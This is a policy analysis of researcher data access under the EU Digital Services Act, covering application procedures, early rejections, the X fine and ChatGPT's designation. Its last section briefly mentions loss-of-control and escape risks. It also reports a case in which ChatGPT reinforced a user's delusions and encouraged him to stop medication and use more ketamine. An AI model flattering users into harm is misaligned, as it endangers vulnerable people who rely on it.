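The company behind each designated service must first publish a data catalogue, which describes the data that researchers can request and how the company organises it. The catalogue should cover data related to the risks that the company identified in its annual risk assessment and to its measures against them. The company must also suggest a suitable means of access for each kind of data. It must update the catalogue and these suggestions regularly, though the delegated act sets no interval.

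The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it does not list. But they may not know what other data a company holds. Van de Kerkhof compares this to ordering dishes that are not on a restaurant's menu without knowing what is in the kitchen. Goanta and colleagues call it a standoff, in which companies expect a precise request from researchers who cannot see what data exists.

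To find a way around the problem, Goanta and colleagues worked through a real case, the 2024 Romanian presidential election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round after evidence emerged of a manipulation campaign on TikTok. The team listed the data needed to study the campaign and searched TikTok's public documents for signs that the company had it. The privacy policy did not mention everything on their list, so they also used the company's help pages and branded content rules. They then checked what researchers could already get from TikTok's research API or from users who donated their own data. Neither source included the data they needed on recommendations and moderation. The API also returned only the "top" 1,000 comments on a video, with no explanation of what "top" meant.

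This is a sensible way to prepare an application, but it takes a lot of work and can uncover only data the company has mentioned somewhere. A researcher studying several platforms would also have to repeat it and file a separate application for each service.

Researchers submit applications through an online portal run by the Commission. Besides proving that they meet the conditions, they describe:

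- the data they want, including its format and scope;
- why they need it, and for how long;
- the research they will do with it;
- the risks to privacy, security and confidentiality, and how they will reduce them.

If researchers could get the same data elsewhere, the Digital Services Coordinator has to consider whether their request is justified. Poor data quality in a platform's public API would be a good reason for the request, but the researchers may have to demonstrate that the quality is poor.

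They also write a short summary naming the research topic, the service and the data, which the company sees if the application succeeds. An earlier draft of the delegated act required an abstract of the project, and critics feared that a company that knew what researchers were looking for might tamper with the data. Seiling and colleagues explain that the final version reduced this risk by requiring less information about the project.

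Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the service is based. The coordinator in the researcher's country makes only an initial assessment, and the one where the service is based always makes the final decision. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, encourages EU researchers to apply in their own country first because it expects many applications. It accepts documents only in English or Irish.

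The coordinator where the service is based has 80 working days (about four months) from the date of the application to decide. During that time it can consult independent experts and data protection authorities. If it needs longer, it must give the researcher its reasons and a new date, but the delegated act sets no limit on the extension.

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, a formal demand that states what data the researchers should receive, how, and between which dates. It also publishes an overview of the request on the portal. If it rejects the application, it must tell the researcher why, and the researcher can apply again. Coimisiún na Meán does not publish details of rejected applications on the portal, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether coordinators are too strict.

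### When a company objects

A company that receives a reasoned request has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change it. It can do so only by claiming that it does not have the data, or that giving access would lead to significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Commercial considerations do not justify an automatic refusal and at most justify a different means of access, perhaps with stricter security.

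The company also has to propose an alternative, either another way of providing the data or other data that would serve the same purpose. For example, it might offer totals instead of records of individual users, which could be a reasonable compromise for some projects but useless for others. The coordinator has 15 days to decide whether to accept.

Van de Kerkhof objects that neither the researcher nor the coordinator has much opportunity to verify what the company tells them. If a company claims not to hold some data, researchers cannot disprove the claim from its incomplete catalogue. They must largely take the company's word, as readers of the voluntary reports do. Similarly, a company's engineers understand the weak points of its systems far better than a national media regulator does.

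Under the delegated act, a company has to substantiate its objection to a data request, so a bare denial should fail. If the company says it lacks the data, for instance because the data doesn't exist or the company can't decrypt it, the coordinator considers whether the problem is permanent or temporary. If the company objects on security grounds, the coordinator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the planned means of access already reduces the risk. The coordinator can ask either side for more information and consult independent experts.

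The coordinator could probably also use its own powers under Article 40 to demand internal records if it suspected a company of evading the law. So van de Kerkhof's objection applies more strongly to researchers than to coordinators. But a regulator would struggle to investigate a large company's databases within 15 days, and asking for more information does not extend the deadline. If the company replies late or only in part, the coordinator has to decide with the information it has. The procedure will work much better if coordinators treat a vague answer as a failure by the company to substantiate its objection.

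Seiling and colleagues suggest checking the catalogues against companies' other documents and employees' presentations before any dispute arises. If an engineer has described a dataset at a conference, the company will find it harder to deny that the dataset exists.

A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision has five working days to request mediation, which the coordinator can decline. If the coordinator agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the request to appoint a mediator and begin. The company pays for the mediation, which can last up to 40 working days. The coordinator must tell the researcher about the request but can choose whether to invite the researcher to take part. If the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands.

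Coimisiún na Meán points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act expressly gives companies a right to refuse or appeal. But taking part in mediation doesn't stop either side from going to court, and a lawsuit could presumably delay access for much longer than mediation.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data catalogue | Company | Regular updates, with no fixed interval |
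| Apply | Researcher | None |
| Assess the application; issue a reasoned request or explain the rejection | Coordinator | 80 working days, longer in justified cases |
| Submit an amendment request | Company | 15 days after receiving the reasoned request |
| Decide on the amendment request | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Request mediation | Company | 5 working days after that decision |
| Appoint a mediator and begin | Company and coordinator | 20 working days after the request for mediation |
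| Finish mediation | Company and coordinator | At most 40 working days after it begins |
| Give access | Company | The date in the reasoned request |
| Report that access has begun or ended | Company | 3 working days |
| Publish the results | Researcher | A reasonable period after the research ends |

Seiling and colleagues calculate that the time limits add up to at most 175 working days, or close to nine months. Van de Kerkhof gets 150 because he leaves out the 25 working days for requesting and starting mediation. Both count the two 15-day limits as working days, but the DSA specifies only "days", so the true maximum may be slightly lower than 175.

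Seiling and colleagues seem too optimistic in calling their figure an upper bound that researchers can plan around, because the coordinator can extend the first 80 days and the company then gets a "reasonable period" to provide the data. Even when the company raises no objection, a researcher could easily wait more than four months. Van de Kerkhof warns that researchers on short contracts might receive their data after their funding has run out. The procedure is therefore better suited to studying a past election than to monitoring one that is under way.

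### How researchers receive the data

The reasoned request specifies how the researchers will get access. The company might send them the data, which lets them store it on their own systems and combine it with other sources. For more sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data but cannot take it away. The company or a third party can run the environment.

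The coordinator in the country where the service is based chooses between these options. Researchers suggest a method in their application and companies suggest one in their catalogues, but neither suggestion is binding. Van de Kerkhof notes that researchers have no formal role if the coordinator and the company then discuss the method. An unsuitable environment could make the data almost useless, for example if researchers could not run the software they needed.

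The delegated act contains some protection against that. Before requiring a secure environment, the coordinator has to obtain documents showing that the operator:

- guards against unauthorised reading, copying, changing or removal of the data;
- gives each researcher an individual login, with access only to the data in the request;
- keeps logs for long enough to audit what happened in the environment;
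- provides enough computing power for the project;
- monitors whether these measures work.

Companies cannot restrict storage or the use of standard analytical tools in ways that might hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes those restrictions. They must also supply the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as explanations of each variable and logs of changes. If such a document would expose a significant vulnerability, the company must notify the coordinator and, where possible, offer an alternative.

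For researchers, running their own analyses would be an improvement on Meta's election project. But a company that operates the environment also keeps the logs, and its staff might be able to work out from them what the researchers are looking for. A third-party operator would reduce that risk. The delegated act requires the company to pay for mediation but has no rule on who would pay for a third party's environment.

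A secure environment also cannot show that the data inside it is complete, and incomplete data was the problem with Facebook's dataset of shared links. Under the delegated act, the company tells the coordinator when it has given access, but nobody has to check routinely whether anything is missing. Researchers would have to find the gaps themselves, perhaps by comparing the data with figures the company has published elsewhere.

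Other academics will find it hard to check the results too. Under Coimisiún na Meán's guidance, vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone outside the approved team, including the reviewers of their papers. Another team could learn what to ask for from the published overview of a request, but it would have to apply separately and could wait another 80 working days for a decision.

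## What has the Digital Services Act delivered to researchers so far?

By mid-September 2026, researchers had obtained public data under the DSA, often with difficulty, but no non-public data. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in Hamburg on September 16 that coordinators had not yet approved any application for such data under Article 40(4), according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Applications had been open for almost eleven months.

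### Non-public data

Coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and common subjects included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that nobody had obtained access yet but that national regulators were getting closer to granting it, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

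A coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide. For an application that arrived on May 19, that period ended around September 10. So when Weller spoke, coordinators should have decided all 49 cases, unless they had extended the deadline or were waiting for applicants to fix something. Weller described several rounds of questions before a coordinator will consider approval, which probably explains much of the delay. The Irish regulator does not publish details of rejections, so it is unclear how many of the 49 have failed.

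One team has described its rejection in detail. Catalina Goanta had already helped to work out what data a study of TikTok's role in the 2024 Romanian election would need. In October 2025, on the day the portal opened, she and two colleagues applied for some of it. They wanted public posts that TikTok's research API failed to return, along with non-public data such as the posts users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, turned them down on February 19, 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don’t succeed*, report that they failed five of the seven criteria:

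- proof that they qualified as researchers;
- independence from commercial interests;
- data security and confidentiality;
- the need for the data and the time frames requested;
- what they would publish, given the privacy concerns.

Although the three applicants work full-time at universities, they failed the first requirement because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the whole procedure ran under Irish law. Their security plan followed standards that had satisfied research funders. Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work.

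Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for applying too early and treating a legal procedure like a grant application. That seems a little harsh, since the Irish regulator's guidance for applicants appeared only in February 2026. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the guidance the day after their application was rejected.

In another early application, made in October 2025, AlgorithmWatch requested data on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, wrote in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it wanted to know how many people still visit a website after a search and how many stay on Google's page to read the summary. It fears that news outlets will lose the visitors who keep them in business.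 Only Google can count the searches that end on its own page, since publishers can count only the visitors who reach their sites.

AlgorithmWatch checked a different claim without Google's help. It says Google had promised not to show Overviews on news or politics. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch's staff easily found some, including several that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office. By late October such Overviews had become rarer, but the non-profit could not tell whether its coalition's complaint to the German regulator had prompted the change.

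AlgorithmWatch filed the data request with Germany's coordinator, though Ireland's makes the final decision for Google. If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch still did not have the data in mid-September 2026. It had submitted an earlier request, about chatbots and the European Parliament elections, on February 17, 2024. The rules were supposed to take effect that day, but they took effect 20 months later, long after the elections.

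### Public data

Companies decide applications for public data themselves, and their decisions vary widely. The best-known outside count comes from the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a joint project of two German research institutions. Researchers report their applications to it through an online form, the *DSA40 Data Access Tracker*. By July 2026 it had recorded 46 applications, of which companies had approved 20 and rejected 14, according to WIRED's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026). TikTok had approved 11 of 13, while X had rejected 11 of 23.

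These numbers are rough. In March, two members of the project said that X rejected about three quarters of applications (Bruns, 2026, *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*). The July count gives 48%, perhaps because it includes undecided applications. The sample is also small. TikTok told WIRED that it had approved 130 applications in the EU in the second half of 2025 alone, ten times the tracker's total for TikTok. The project's coordinator, LK Seiling, thinks the true rejection rate is higher than the tracker shows. But it could be lower if researchers with a grievance are more likely to fill in the form.

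Still, a survey of researchers in the 2025 paper *Post-Post-API Age* supports the general picture. Most of those who had applied had been rejected or had heard nothing. Many others had not applied, sometimes because they did not know the programmes existed.

Giada Marino and her colleagues asked five online marketplaces for public data on products such as toys, cosmetics and e-cigarettes, to study the risks to children. Bruns (2026) gives the results in *Exposing Very Large Online Marketplace Platforms’ Deliberate Frustration of Data Access Requests*:

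| Company | Time taken | What the team received |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | 2 days | Access to an API |
| Meta | About 2 months | Its general research tools |
| Temu | 78 days | Structured tables |
| Shein | 101 days | Structured tables, after legal obstacles |
| Amazon | Longer than Shein | Permission to scrape its website |

Scraping means using software to copy data from web pages. The team had to change its research plans because the companies supplied different information for different periods.

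A company can also approve an application and then provide poor data. In *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested Meta's and TikTok's research tools. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, they ran test accounts on TikTok and Meta's Instagram and recorded every post the apps recommended. They then requested the same posts through the research tools.

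*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that about half of the Instagram posts in its sample were missing from Meta's tool because the tool excludes accounts with too few followers. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, as did roughly twice that share of the political ones. Some of the posts that became unavailable already had millions of views. For each post that remained, TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sends to a user's browser. The missing information included moderation labels and signs that a platform had made a post less visible.

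Some of these limits may protect privacy. People who delete a post may not want researchers to keep it, and someone with 50 followers is hardly a public figure. But Instagram had recommended the missing posts to strangers, so it is hard to argue that they were private. The gaps also bias research, because posts that break the rules are among the most likely to disappear.

Bekavac and Mayer could measure the gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw. The academics who used Facebook's flawed link dataset had no such copy, and researchers usually can't make one when the data isn't public.

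### The case against X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access to public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes what the Commission found in X's internal documents. For five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X sometimes took more than a month to reply to applicants but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

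X had also read the law narrowly. It rejected researchers outside the EU and argued that studies had to be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission disagreed, and under its reading a researcher in the United States may collect posts about elections around the world if this helps to explain threats to European ones. Companies may not demand a university affiliation for public data, charge fees that restrict research, or forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X's claim that the data was confidential was especially weak because the company sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

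X appealed in February 2026 and called the investigation "incomplete and superficial". Meanwhile, it had to submit a plan to comply with the decision. The Commission accepted the plan on July 16, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026), and gave X six months to carry it out. X promised free access, faster decisions and fairer screening, and will undergo an independent audit.

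The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had judged the plan "overall inadequate". The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying some of the requirements. Bekavac and Palmieri think it is still weak on what researchers will receive. X offers "appropriate volumes of data" but does not define them. It will state that its terms don't forbid eligible researchers from scraping, but it could still block them by technical means. The audit may also check only that X has an application process, without comparing the data X supplies with what users see.

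The case shows that the Commission can force a company to change its rules, but slowly. If X meets its January 2027 deadline, researchers will have waited more than three years for it to do what the law has required since 2023.

AliExpress settled instead, and the Commission counts the company's commitments as part of its enforcement of researchers' access to public data. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments before the Commission reaches a final decision. AliExpress was by far the fastest company in Marino's test. The commitments may be one reason, though a single request is weak evidence.

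Proceedings against Meta and TikTok were still open in July 2026. The Commission had said that both may have set up burdensome procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data. These proceedings could matter more than the X case because they concern companies that do approve applications.

Researchers can also sue platforms for data. According to WIRED, the non-profit Democracy Reporting International applied to X in April 2024 for data on political debate before Germany's federal election. X refused in November, and the non-profit sued in February 2025, the month of the vote. A court ruled that X should have granted access. X later refused its request for data for a study of Hungary's election, and a Berlin court ruled that the case belonged in Ireland. The non-profit won on appeal, but its research officer Duncan Allen said it had to keep asking whether such lawsuits were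 worth the time and money.

### Why non-public data is slower still

The companies' data catalogues give researchers little help in deciding what to request. Weller called them superficial. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared the catalogues published from November 2025 onwards. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and APIs. TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables that favoured numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range of data, including experiments on its users and documents about content moderation, so a company can evidently publish a useful catalogue without seriously harming its business.

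The catalogues differ partly because neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". When the Commission consulted on its draft rules in late 2024, Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to providing raw data. Meta said companies should not have to create data they did not already have. This is partly reasonable, because building a new logging system for every study would be expensive. But if companies only have to supply what they already record, they can avoid scrutiny of a risk by never measuring it.

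The recitals to the delegated act (introductory notes that help courts interpret it) mention internal documentation. That makes the narrowest definitions hard to defend, but no coordinator has yet had to enforce a broader one. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) proposes a minimum list of data that every platform would have to make available, including data on how accounts coordinate, which would spare researchers some of the guessing.

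Much of the remaining delay arises because Ireland's regulator makes most of the final decisions. Around the end of 2025, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) was still recruiting staff for vetted-researcher work, with job applications closing on January 13, 2026. By then, the first researchers' applications were more than halfway through their 80 working days. The law firm Matheson, in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, adds that the regulator has to weigh confidentiality, data protection and copyright law, consult more parties than usual, and keep supervising researchers after they receive the data. Matheson also expects companies that dispute a researcher's right to any data to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law. A cautious regulator might therefore spend extra time making its first approval hard to overturn.

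Applying also takes a lot of work. According to Weller, applicants must follow the international information security standards ISO 27001 and 27002, write a data management plan and assess the risks to people's privacy. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. If a team is spread across several universities, they may also need contracts on who is liable for a leak.

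Few grants cover this work. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, describe a circular problem in which researchers need data to win funding and funding to obtain data. They suggest classifying datasets by sensitivity and writing standard agreements for each class, which would let a university reuse most of an earlier application. That seems more promising than lowering the security requirements, because a leak of non-public user data would hurt those users and probably discredit the scheme.

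### Objections from the United States

American politicians have attacked the DSA as censorship. On January 28, 2026, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published the Commission's decision against X and called it a secret censorship decision. The committee had obtained the document under subpoena. A 160-page report and a hearing followed. President Trump's government has also criticised the law, and Pierri and colleagues write that opponents have used the threat of tariffs against it.

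Marsh and Seiling reply that the Commission had to publish the decision anyway, and that the part on researchers concerned posts anyone could already see. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Marsh leads technology research at AlgorithmWatch and Seiling coordinates the DSA40 project. But they are right about what the decision covers. It required X to share data with researchers, which does not involve removing anyone's posts. The Commission presents data access as a matter of academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

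The critics' worry makes more sense if it is about the law as a whole. Researchers may use the data to show that a platform does too little about disinformation, and the Commission could then press the platform to act. Anyone who opposes that pressure has a reason to oppose the research that supports it. The related charge that the EU singles out American companies is weaker, because Peers calculates that nearly half of the companies with designated services are not American.

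The dispute could affect researchers even if the law stays the same. Pierri and colleagues report that political pressure and legal costs have already led whole research labs to close. A university that depends on American funding might reasonably hesitate to support an application for X's internal data.

### Slow start or structural fault?

The lack of approvals by September 2026 looks mostly like a slow start. The first applicants had no Irish guidance, the regulator was still hiring, and at least one team made mistakes that later teams can easily avoid. Pierri and colleagues had predicted that the first requests would be slow because researchers and regulators were unused to each other's expectations. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose request was rejected, still think strict checks are right for data this sensitive.

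Regulators have not yet approved any application, so no company has received a reasoned request or had to hand over non-public data, propose an alternative or enter mediation. Companies have most reason to resist once they receive a request, and their objections could add many months to the delays, which so far have arisen mainly between researchers and regulators.

The longer record on public data suggests which problems will last. The Commission has made progress against outright refusals, but after three years companies still largely decide what counts as public and which details to leave out. Access to non-public data has a similar weakness, because applicants will learn to fill in the forms correctly but still won't know what is missing from a company's catalogue. Fixing that would probably require the Commission to set a minimum standard for catalogues and penalise companies that fall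 short.

The European Commission has begun a review in which researchers could ask for this. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, opens a call for evidence that runs from December 4, 2026 to January 22, 2027, for an evaluation due by November 2027. The announcement lists several parts of the law that the Commission will examine, such as complaint systems and codes of conduct. It does not mention researcher access, but researchers can still raise it. They will have little time to report on X's new system, because the company's six-month period ends about a week before the call closes.

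## Which frontier AI risks could Digital Services Act access cover?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), making it the first chatbot to come under the law's strictest rules. From January 2027, researchers will have a legal route to non-public data about ChatGPT if they need the data to study a systemic risk, as the DSA uses the term.

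The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* briefly explains that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The DSA's definition, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, covers services that let users search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format", so a paragraph written by a model can count as a search result. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, called the classification defensible partly for that reason. Two days after the announcement, the Commission had not published the decision itself, so lawyers were relying on the press release.

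The Commission could instead have classified ChatGPT as an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* explains that this was risky because platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, and OpenAI might have argued that ChatGPT's answers were other people's content too.

ChatGPT easily passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. When it was designated, OpenAI's published figure was 159.1 million users of its search function, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026.

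From January, OpenAI has to assess the DSA systemic risks that ChatGPT creates, mitigate them and submit to an independent audit every year. It also has to publish a repository of the ads it shows and give data to vetted researchers. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover. Because OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán will decide on researchers' applications for data.

The vetted route matters more for a chatbot than for a social network. Article 40(12) lets researchers request a service's publicly accessible data, which includes millions of posts on a social network but very little on ChatGPT, where conversations are private. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) notes that users can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations. It does have a searchable collection of custom GPTs, which are versions of the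 chatbot that users build and publish.

### Conversations without a search

The DSA should now cover a voter's question to ChatGPT about who is standing in a local election, but may not cover a half-hour conversation about whom to vote for, Politico reported, according to The Next Web. Much of what worries safety researchers happens in conversations like the half-hour one.

The narrow reading starts from the definition, which is about searching websites. OpenAI's user figures count only people who use search, as its spokesperson confirmed in remarks relayed by PYMNTS. The EU AI Act also gives this reading some support. Under Recital 119, one of the Act's introductory notes, AI systems may provide search engines "to the extent that" a chatbot searches the web and works the results into its answer. That wording suggests that the chatbot's other functions are not part of a search engine.

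Marco Bassini of Tilburg University points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA regulates intermediaries, which normally handle content that others have produced, while a chatbot writes most of its own output. The comparison with a search engine is even weaker when ChatGPT answers without consulting any website. But Bassini treats the scope of the designation as an open question, because the Commission counted the users of ChatGPT's search function and then designated "ChatGPT".

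The broad reading relies mainly on Article 34(1), which requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and from the way people use the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be a related system. The Commission seems to allow for this, since it expects its new investigative powers to extend to "any related system" where applicable. If chats count under Article 34(1), researchers could request data to study their risks, because Article 40(4) gives access for research on the risks covered by Article 34(1).

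Search and chat are also hard to separate in practice, because they share an interface and ChatGPT can search without being asked. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore count all of ChatGPT's users towards the threshold. They add that ChatGPT searches the web for at least 46% of prompts, but they cite a Forbes article whose title is about company culture, so the number needs better support. They also argue that even a model without web access does the job of a search engine, because it answers questions using patterns it learned from much of the internet. This seems to stretch the definition too far, since it would make almost any general-purpose model a search engine.

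Earlier designations don't settle whether designating an app brings its private conversations under the strictest rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat as a whole, although it did so because of the app's social network and not its messaging service. They use this example to explain why the Commission did not split ChatGPT into parts. OpenAI could use it to argue that private conversations remain outside the strictest rules even when the whole app is designated.

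The "related system" argument still looks stronger than the case for excluding chats. If the same model and safety filters produce both search and chat answers, OpenAI can hardly assess one properly while ignoring the other. The narrow reading would also have the odd result that OpenAI could reduce its legal duties by making ChatGPT search less often. OpenAI's data catalogue will be an early sign of its own position. If the catalogue covers only searches, researchers who want chat data will have to argue against the narrow reading.

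### Two legal meanings of systemic risk

Two EU laws require companies to deal with "systemic risk", but the term means something different in each. Under the DSA, the question is whether a large service contributes to the kinds of harm the law lists, such as damage to elections. Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on those models.

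| | Systemic risk in the DSA | Systemic risk in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law examines | A service with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | A general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities |
| Where the risk comes from | The service's design, its functioning, or people's use of it | What the most capable models can do |
| Typical concerns | Illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; minors, health and well-being | Biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; autonomous hacking; large-scale manipulation |

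Mast suggests a sensible division, in which the AI Act covers risks in the model and the DSA also covers how people use the service built on it. The AI Act would cover a model's ability to help design a pathogen, even before anyone had used the model to do so. The DSA would be the more natural law to apply if ChatGPT often gave bad advice to suicidal teenagers, a harm that requires no advanced capability.

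Some harms may fall between the DSA and the AI Act. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act's guidance concentrates on "so-called existential risks" more than on fundamental rights. The Next Web concludes that a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot is not a systemic risk under the AI Act and may not be a search risk under the DSA. Its claim about the AI Act is too firm, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health and fundamental rights. But regulators are likely to focus on the dangers named in their guidance. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify how existing rules cover emotional dependency and addictive design in chatbots.

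### Sorting the risks

Researchers can get data about a frontier AI risk only if the harm matches something on the DSA's list, comes from a designated service or a related system, and affects the EU. Some risks match the list but don't come from such a service or system.

| Frontier risk | Coverage | Basis in the DSA | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to minors | Plain | Named in the list | Whether chats without a search count |
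| Harm to users' mental health | Plain | Named in the list | Whether chats without a search count |
| Misleading answers about elections | Plain | Named in the list | The same doubt, though only for some answers |
| Illegal content | Plain | Named in the list | Whether an answer to one person is "dissemination" |
| Help with cyberattacks | Arguable | Public security | Attackers may use other products |
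| Help with biological weapons | Arguable | Public security | Researchers need to test the model, not only see data |
| Models used only inside the company | Apparently none | None clear | They are not part of the service |
| Loss of control before release | Apparently none | None clear | There is no service yet |
| Training decisions | Mostly none | The service's "design", in some cases | Access to internal documents is uncertain |

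The case for the first group is strong even though the DSA's drafters were not thinking of chatbots. Elections are the easiest example because questions about candidates and polling places often need current information, which should lead ChatGPT to search. Outsiders can already test such answers, but with vetted access they could also learn how many EU voters asked and which sources ChatGPT relied on. The DSA also names media pluralism, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI should assess how its choice of sources affects publishers. Researchers could then ask OpenAI for the kind of data AlgorithmWatch has requested about Google's AI Overviews.

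Mental health risks fit the list just as well, but the relevant conversations are less likely to involve a search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation into a man whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and to use more ketamine. That kind of exchange doesn't require a web search. If the DSA does cover such exchanges, the Commission could require safeguards inside the app. Il Sole 24 Ore suggests that these might include emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

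Illegal content is a difficult case because the Act refers to its "dissemination". A social network can spread one illegal post to a million people, while ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user. Lorente and Gardhouse consider the danger comparable because a user can get illegal material on demand, adapted to what they already understand. They seem right about the risk, but OpenAI could argue that sending an answer to the person who asked for it is not dissemination, and a court might agree.

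Cyber and biological misuse fall under "public security" in the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse place phishing and the design of biological threats there, and the DSA covers risks from the use of a service as well as from its design. A vetted researcher might ask for figures on how often ChatGPT's filters blocked requests for help with either in the EU, or for the results of OpenAI's tests of those filters.

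This would be useful but would leave out much of what evaluators want. The Commission designated ChatGPT, not everything OpenAI sells, and attackers who automate their work may prefer an API or a coding tool. Article 40(4) also gives researchers a right to data, and does not clearly oblige a company to let them question a version without safeguards or train the model further. Model weights are literally data, but a coordinator seems very unlikely to agree that a university team should receive a copy of ChatGPT's.

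Digital Services Act access does not seem to cover models that a company uses only internally. The internal AI agents that METR assessed at four developers, for example, have no EU users and are not part of a search engine. There may be exceptions. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to monitor ChatGPT conversations, researchers could plausibly call it a related system and ask how many dangerous conversations it missed. They still could not ask whether the model might escape the company's control.

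Training decisions are the most mixed case. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a model's design, from its training data onwards, affects the quality of information reaching millions of people. On that view, researchers could ask which training changes made ChatGPT more likely to agree with its users, since such agreement could harm people with delusions. A decision to train a more dangerous model, or to spend less on safety research, has no such link to the service. Even when a training decision is linked to the service, it is uncertain whether Article 40(4) covers internal documents about it.

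### A request about users in distress

Suppose a university team wants to test OpenAI's estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that its changes had cut undesired responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. No vetted researcher has tried this, so the following is a sketch of how an application might go.

The team would name serious harm to mental well-being as the DSA systemic risk, and would probably add harm to minors. It could use both purposes that Article 40(4) allows, because the first claim is about the size of a risk and the second is about whether a measure against that risk works. The research would have to concern the EU, so the team would ask only about EU users.

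It might request:

- weekly counts of EU users whom OpenAI's classifier flagged for suicidal planning or intent, and of all active EU users, split by age group and language;
- a description of the classifier, its known error rates, and the dates on which OpenAI changed it;
- a random sample of flagged conversations from before and after a change to the model, without names or account details;
- a random sample of conversations just below the classifier's threshold;
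- a marker on each answer showing whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

The team would propose to read the conversations in a secure processing environment, where clinicians could label them but not copy them. It would also need to justify the number of conversations. Suppose that clinicians judged 20% of the replies undesirable before a change and 7% after it, which is a fall of 65%. With 400 conversations from each period, that would be 80 bad replies and then 28. The 95% range for the ratio of the new rate to the old one is:

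ratio = (28/400) ÷ (80/400) = 0.35

range = 0.35 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/80 − 1/400 + 1/28 − 1/400)), or about 0.23 to 0.53

So the true fall would probably lie between 47% and 77%. With 100 conversations from each period and the same percentages, the range would be about 21% to 85%, too wide for the team to tell a modest improvement from a very large one. A request for 800 conversations is therefore easier to defend than one for 200 or for 100,000. The team would also have to ask OpenAI to use the same version of the classifier to select both samples. Otherwise, a change in who gets flagged could look like a change in how ChatGPT treats them.

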